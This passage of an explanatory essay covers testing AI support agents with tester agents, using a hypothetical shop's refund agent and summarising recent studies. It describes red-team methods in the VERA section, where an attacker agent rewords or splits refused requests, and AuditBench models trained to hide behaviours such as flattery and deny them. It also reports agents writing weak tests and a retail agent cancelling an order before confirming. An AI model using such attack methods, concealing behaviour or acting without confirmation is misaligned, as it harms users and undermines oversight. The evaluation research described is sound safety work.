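The paper is a conceptual argument, and Enoiu says its claims remain interpretive without case studies. Other research does show that a superficial check of agents' tests wouldn't be enough. In *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), Banik examined 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak checks or no explicit ones. Banik classified the changes by their syntax, so some of those files may have had good checks elsewhere. Still, a manager who counted test files would greatly overestimate how much the tests verify.

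Enoiu suggests measuring how often people accept incorrect claims, challenge an agent's output and look at its evidence. The shop could do this by occasionally giving its developers a test report with a known mistake, such as a pass for a voucher test that never ran. If nobody notices the mistake, the developers' approval of a report is little evidence that it is correct.

### Who pays for false reports

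An agent can write a report in minutes that someone else may need hours to disprove. When a shop's own staff check the reports, the shop pays for both the agent and the checking, so the owner has a reason to improve the tester. That reason is weaker when outsiders do the checking. Suppose 20 shops test the same free voucher program and each sends its volunteer maintainers six false reports. At 20 minutes per report, the maintainers spend 40 hours checking them, but each shop knows of at most the two hours spent on its own reports.

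Checking an agent's reports takes maintainers' time. The curl team, for example, spent hours on five supposed vulnerabilities. A false report can also do harm if someone follows its advice. Even correct reports can arrive faster than people can fix the faults.

The sender should therefore do most of the checking. Before the shop reports a fault to anyone outside, an agent can repeat the steps on a fresh copy of the software and search for earlier reports of the same fault. A person should then read the report and confirm that the expected behaviour comes from the program's documentation. The shop can also limit how many unanswered reports it has at once. These checks will delay some real reports, so a serious security fault should go to the front of the queue.

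### The case for supervised testers

Most of these harms have ordinary remedies. A test copy with its own data and login prevents most side effects and also protects the shop from careless human testers. Lee's repair system failed in many ways, but Lee still concludes that such systems can be useful when people control what the tests check and the harness limits what the agents can do.

The alternative to testing with agents is often less testing. *Testing with Coding Agents* discusses a comparison in which only about 40% of code changes included tests, with or without an agent's help. Not every change needs a new test, but few teams have time to try everything a customer might do. Supervised agents have found important faults, including the four at Meta that would have caused serious failures.

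A rough calculation shows when a testing agent would be worth the cost of supervising it. Suppose a developer at the shop spends five hours a week reading its reports at $60 an hour, or $3,900 a quarter. If a broken checkout loses $1,000 an hour and staff usually take five hours to notice, preventing one such failure per quarter would save $5,000. That would cover the developer's time and leave $1,100 for running the agent. The developer could save most of the $3,900 by approving the reports unread, but the shop would then be relying on the agent alone.

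## Agents that test other agents

The shop can also use a tester agent on its support agent. The tester works out what might go wrong with a refund, plays a customer who could cause it, examines what the support agent did and gives a verdict. People planned the kettle test by writing Dana's story, the policy and the acceptable end states. An agent that plans its own tests could try far more situations, but the shop would then depend on one model to judge another.

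### From the agent's code to a difficult customer

*Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2025) describes a tester that goes through all of these stages. It first reads the tested agent's code and maps the states a conversation can be in and what moves it between them. It looks for unreachable states, unhandled errors and faulty retries. It then asks the developer about the agent's purpose, one question at a time, and searches the web for papers and bug reports about similar systems.

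OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, uses all this to list weaknesses the agent might have, what would trigger each one, and how it would show up in a conversation. The developer approves or corrects the list. For the shop, one entry might be "the customer gives two different delivery dates for the same kettle".

Each suspected weakness gets a series of up to three tests. For each test, o3 invents a customer with a goal and a manner, such as vague or impatient, and a smaller model writes the customer's messages. o3 then reads the transcript and scores the agent from 1 to 10.

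The score determines how hard the next test will be. Difficulty also runs from 1 to 10 and starts at 5.5. If the agent scores *s* on a test of difficulty *d*, that test suggests a new difficulty of:

q = d + 3 × (2σ((s − 5.5) / 2) − 1)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which always lies between 0 and 1, so one test can move the difficulty by at most three points. The tester then averages the suggestions from all the tests in the series, using these weights:

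w = e^(−|s − 5.5| / 3)

Tests with middling scores count most, because a test that is far too easy or too hard for the agent reveals little about its limits. Suppose the support agent scores 9 on the first test, which suggests a difficulty of 7.6 for the next. It scores 4 at that level, which suggests 6.5. The weighted average of the two sets the third test at 6.9. The difficulty moves towards the point where the agent starts to fail, but the tester doesn't shift tests from the agent's strengths to its weaknesses.

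### Compared with ten people

The published version of *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) compares its testing agent with ten professional annotators. Both examined the same two agents, a travel planner and a writer of Wikipedia-style articles. Each annotator invented three customers per agent, talked to the agent as each of them, and scored the results on the tester's rubrics. The tester needed 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators' round took ten days, including scheduling.

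The table shows some of the weaknesses. A higher score means that the agent coped better.

| Agent and possible weakness | Annotators who noted it | Full tester's score | Score without code reading and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Travel: forgets or contradicts earlier details** | 7 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| **Travel: tone** | 5 | None | None |
| **Travel: contradictory requests** | 0 | 8.9 | None |
| **Articles: citations** | 8 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
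| **Articles: forgets or contradicts earlier details** | 4 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| **Articles: contradictory requests** | 0 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

Komoravolu and Mrini conclude that the tester found more diverse and more severe failures than the annotators, but the scores only partly support this. The tester covered five categories that no annotator reported, but the travel planner scored above 8 in four of them, so it mostly passed these tests. The article writer's trouble with contradictory requests is a better example of a weakness the annotators missed. Nobody had a list of the real faults in either agent, so the comparison can't show how many the tester or the annotators overlooked.

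The tester never detected problems with tone, which five annotators noted in the travel planner and three in the article writer. Komoravolu and Mrini recommend using the tester for quick, deep probes and having people review tone and style. A shop whose customers are often upset would need that human review.

Without code reading and web search, the tester found fewer and vaguer weaknesses. The variance of its scores rose from 3.23 to 7.15 on the weaknesses that people had also noted. Some of that increase may be chance, since each score is based on only a few conversations. Removing code reading and web search together also doesn't show which one mattered.

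The model that designs each test also grades it. Komoravolu and Mrini found that the judge needs to know what a test is for, but they acknowledge that this arrangement is circular and may favour failures that stand out to language models over ones that bother people.

### Testing through the chat window

A tester can also work without seeing the agent's code. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AgentEval, a tester of this kind, and tried it on the four customer-service agents of τ³-bench. It holds 12 to 16 exploratory conversations and maps the agent's steps and the customer actions that connect them. Then it tests each step by doing something awkward there, such as withdrawing a request just before the agent should ask for confirmation. A separate judge reads the conversation and marks it as pass,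 fail or inconclusive.

AgentEval found faults in a retail agent. When a customer exchanged a $94.01 kettle for a $102.02 one, the agent quoted a difference of $7.01 but charged the correct $8.01. It cancelled a $360.55 order before asking the customer to confirm, then said that the cancellation couldn't be undone. It also refused to show someone another customer's order but revealed the city, state and ZIP code of the shipping address.

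A tester that sees only the chat can't detect a tool that silently changes the amount of a refund. It also takes its expected prices from what the agent said during the exploratory conversations, so if the agent gave a wrong price, the tester treats that price as correct, as happens with the fault-enforcing tests that agents write for code. The shop owns its support agent, so it can avoid both problems by giving the tester the database and the returns policy.

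### Verdicts from the environment

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a system that bases its verdicts on such records wherever it can. VERA tests whether an attacker can make an agent do harm. An agent first read about 800 research papers and sorted their contents into 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 kinds of environment, such as email or payments. It added a category only if at least five papers or attack scenarios supported it.

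A language model then combines one item from each list into a concrete goal. For the shop, the goal might be "get a refund on order 1150 by pretending to be its owner". The model also writes a script to create the starting data and a separate program, called a verifier, to check whether the harm happened. VERA reuses both unchanged in every run. This produced 39,078 candidate goals, and VERA turned 1,600 of them into finished cases.

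During a run, a control agent plays the attacker for up to ten turns. It sees the tested agent's replies, tool calls and any changes to the environment. If the tested agent refuses, the control agent rewords the request or splits it into smaller ones.

The verifier judges the agent by the final state of the environment if that is enough, and otherwise by its tool calls. It considers the agent's reply only when the reply itself does harm, for example by revealing a password. An agent that makes a payment it should have refused and then writes "I can't do that" still fails.

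Each case has a version without an attack, one where the attacker writes the user's messages, and one where the attacker can also alter tool results.

| Tested agent | Attack through messages | Attack through messages and tool results | Ordinary task, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | 95.2% | 93.1% | 80.1% |
| **Codex** | 91.1% | 95.8% | 69.1% |
| **Hermes** | 93.4% | 97.8% | 74.8% |
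| **OpenClaw** | 82.8% | 89.1% | 58.0% |
| **Average** | 90.6% | 93.9% | 70.5% |

The first two columns show how often the attack succeeded, and the last shows how often the agent completed its task. The attacker is the agent's own user and can keep trying for ten turns, so these rates aren't comparable with those for a planted review. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which now have successors.

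The 20-point gap between ordinary tasks and attacks through messages doesn't show how much the control agent's adaptation adds, although Feng and colleagues treat it as a measure of this. An ordinary task passes only if everything is right at the end, while an attack needs just one harmful effect. It would be fairer to compare the adaptive attacks with fixed attacks replayed on the same cases. Some ordinary tasks may also have failed because the model wrote faulty starting data or a faulty verifier.

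VERA checks for false alarms more carefully than for missed faults. When the control agent reports success, the verifier has to confirm it. When the control agent reports failure, VERA records that no harm occurred without running the verifier. So if an attack works but the control agent doesn't notice, the tested agent gets credit for resisting it. The shop could easily catch these cases by running the verifier after every conversation.

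### Testing the framework underneath

Developers often build agents on a framework, which is ready-made code for jobs such as reading tool requests and storing memory. A fault in the framework can make an agent fail even when its model works correctly. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested three popular frameworks: LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI.

LogicHunter studies a framework's documentation and examples of its use in real projects. It writes tests that use unusual but valid inputs and check for the expected behavior. If a test fails, an investigating agent reads the source code and documentation and runs small experiments to find out whether the framework or the test is wrong. LogicHunter reports a bug only when four separate investigations all find that the framework is wrong.

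It found 40 previously unknown bugs with 32 underlying causes. Developers confirmed 30 and have fixed 26. In 32 of the 40 bugs, the framework behaved wrongly without raising an unexpected error. For instance, LlamaIndex could store the same fact twice because it kept facts in one Python data type and looked for duplicates in another.

Two developers labelled 1,000 failed tests to measure the investigating agent separately. Only 28 of the tests revealed real bugs. Over five runs, the agent averaged 91% precision and 72% recall. A stronger model that had the documentation but couldn't investigate had 29% precision.

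The four-way agreement accounts for much of that precision. In one comparison, the agent made 36 reports without requiring agreement, 24 of them correct, and 22 reports when agreement was required, 20 of them correct. The requirement removed 10 of the 12 false alarms but also lost four real bugs. That is probably worthwhile when the reports go to busy maintainers, but less so when a missed bug could send refunds to the wrong people.

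Recall was lower, at 61%, on 31 bugs that developers had already found and fixed. Both recall figures exclude bugs that never made a test fail, because LogicHunter discards every test that passes.

### Finding out which part failed

Suppose the tester reports that Dana never got her refund. The support agent may have made a mistake, but it's also possible that the simulated customer gave the wrong order number, the judge misread the policy, or the payment tool failed.

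*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) sorts failures on τ²-bench by whether the agent, the user or the test environment caused them. When people played the customer, the agent succeeded in 61% of conversations. Leaving out failures caused by the user or the environment raised that to 75%. With one simulator built on GPT-5.4 Mini, the same adjustment raised the success rate from 39% to 66%. The adjustment makes simulators easier to compare, but a shop should still count some of the failures that start with a confused customer, because helping confused customers is part of the agent's job.

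A simulated customer can misbehave without it showing in the final score. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the most common fault was giving the agent information too early, which changed the agent's pass rate by only about 4 percentage points. Pursuing the wrong goal was rare but lowered it by 52 points. In one successful conversation, the simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

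Careful design can make such faults rare. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark of agents that search company documents, reports that people checked 194 conversations and found only four with a customer error serious enough to prevent success.

The fault can also lie in the code that connects an agent to a screen. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 335 confirmed failures of this kind in 40 open-source applications. In 119 of them, the software kept running but did the wrong thing. One agent typed a WhatsApp message and clicked "Send", but its own status window covered the button and received the click. A tester that operates the shop's chat page could lose a message the same way and wrongly report that the support agent had ignored the customer.

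The shop therefore has to write down before a run which parts it is testing. Otherwise, each team can explain a failure by claiming that its own component was outside the test. Suppose the support agent passes refunds above $100 to a second agent for approval. If the shop tests the two as one system, Wang and colleagues would treat messages between the agents as internal, and a lost handover is the system's failure. If the second agent belongs to a payment company, it is part of the environment.

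Even with a clear boundary, people may disagree about which step caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. Suppose Dana gives the wrong order number and the agent later refunds the wrong kettle, which can't be undone. The refund is the responsible step, because until then the agent could still have asked her to confirm the item. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several plausible causes. A developer might reasonably make the agent ask for confirmation instead of changing the refund step. Replaying the conversation with one part changed, such as using a scripted customer instead of the simulated one, can help show whether that part mattered.

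### Mistakes that models share

If a support agent and the agent testing it misread "10% off orders over $100" in the same way, the tester will approve the wrong price. Using a different model for each should help, but how much depends on how often the two models make mistakes on the same cases.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. On this scale, 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the models always failed together. Together, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

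A short calculation shows what this could mean for a tester. If two models each have an error rate of *p*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both are wrong about the same case is:

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose the agent and the tester each misjudge 10 out of 100 cases. If their errors were independent, the tester would catch about nine of the agent's ten mistakes. With a correlation of 0.67 between their errors, it would catch about 3.0, and with 0.53, about 4.2. Choosing a tester from another family would therefore catch about one more mistake in ten, but the tester would still miss almost six. The correlations for refund policies may be quite different from those for images, and two wrong models don't always give the same wrong answer.

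Other studies also find that models share errors, but differ on how much this depends on model family. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar benchmark, found that questions chosen because certain models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had answered them wrongly also lowered the scores of other models in the same families. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had 15 models estimate quantities, found strongly shared errors and no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families.

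A judge may also favour text from its own model family. In *CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing, GPT-5.6 Sol scored text from GPT models higher, relative to human ratings, than text from other models. It favoured text from other GPT models about as much as its own, so using a different GPT model as the judge wouldn't avoid this bias. However, the bias didn't change the ranking of the models.

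Adding judges also has limits. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that averaging their scores can cancel mistakes they make independently, but not mistakes they share. The shop gets a more independent check from a refund log, a calculation in code or a person who knows the policy.

### Giving the tester faults to find

The shop can measure its tester by giving it support agents with known faults. *AgentAssay* makes each faulty agent by changing one component, such as the instructions, the tools or the model. The changes in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) include a silently relaxed policy and a tool that returns an error.

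| Version of the support agent | What the tester should report |
|---|---|
| **The instructions no longer require a postcode** | The agent discussed an order without the full identity check |
| **The refund tool pays twice** | The customer got $128 for a $64 kettle |
| **The policy allows 60 days instead of 30** | The agent refunded a kettle that arrived 50 days ago |
| **Only the greeting is different** | Nothing |

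The first three versions measure missed faults, and the last measures false alarms.

Lin and colleagues planted faults in the agents AgentEval was testing. On average, AgentEval caught 28 of 32 agents with altered policies but only 17 of 29 with broken tools. Some of the tool faults it missed did no harm, because the agent worked out the right value anyway or noticed the problem and passed the customer to a person. The researchers planted only faults that could show up in the conversation, so the detection rates would be lower if silent faults were included.

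How someone plants a fault also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, and to deny it. An investigating agent with ordinary chat tools identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%, and to 86.6% on one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The gains were much smaller on models that had learned it from example conversations. A high score on planted faults may therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent finds faults that arise by accident.

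*AuditBench* doesn't measure false alarms, because every model had something to find and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. To measure them, a team also needs subjects without faults. Long and colleagues used 484 test failures that people had confirmed weren't bugs, and LogicHunter's investigator wrongly reported 0.04% of them. A support agent known to be good is harder to find, since any agent built on a model may err. The shop could use a scripted agent whose replies staff have already checked.

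Simulated customers need testing too. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) damaged simulated users by changing their goals, dropping their constraints or making them accept broken work, to test whether measures of simulator quality would detect the damage. Its own set of measures detected all ten kinds.

### Where the checking stops

People should review some of the tester's real verdicts as well, because planted faults cover only the problems somebody thought of. Lin and colleagues used a second model, which could see the code and tool calls, to audit AgentEval's verdicts. The auditor accepted 150 reports of faults as correct, but people who checked those reports confirmed only 86 (57%).

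The researchers chose that auditor by comparing several models with a human expert on 26 tests. The chosen model agreed almost perfectly with the expert about which functions each test covered, but it was much less reliable at deciding whether an agent had done something wrong. A team has to measure a tester's accuracy on the judgment the team will rely on.

The sample should also include passes, to catch missed faults. If 60 randomly chosen passes contain no faults, the error rate among passes could still be about 5%, by the rule of three.

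In principle, every check needs another check. Lin and colleagues used a judge to check the agent, an auditor to check the judge, and people to check the auditor. People make mistakes too, and the two developers who labelled LogicHunter's failures agreed well but not perfectly (κ = 0.77).

In practice, the chain can be short because some answers can be checked without trusting the tester. A developer who removed the postcode check knows it is gone, and the payment log shows whether $64 left the account. Each level also takes less work than the one below. The tester might hold 5,000 conversations, but one person could read 100 transcripts in about a day, which could give the shop a rough idea of the tester's error rates. The shop can stop when another check is unlikely to change what it does. If staff will approve every refund whether the tester catches 80% or 90% of faults, a more exact figure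 isn't worth another week's work.

The shop has to repeat the exercise when it changes the tester's model or instructions. It should also do so when it changes the support agent's model, because the new agent may share blind spots with the tester that the old one didn't.
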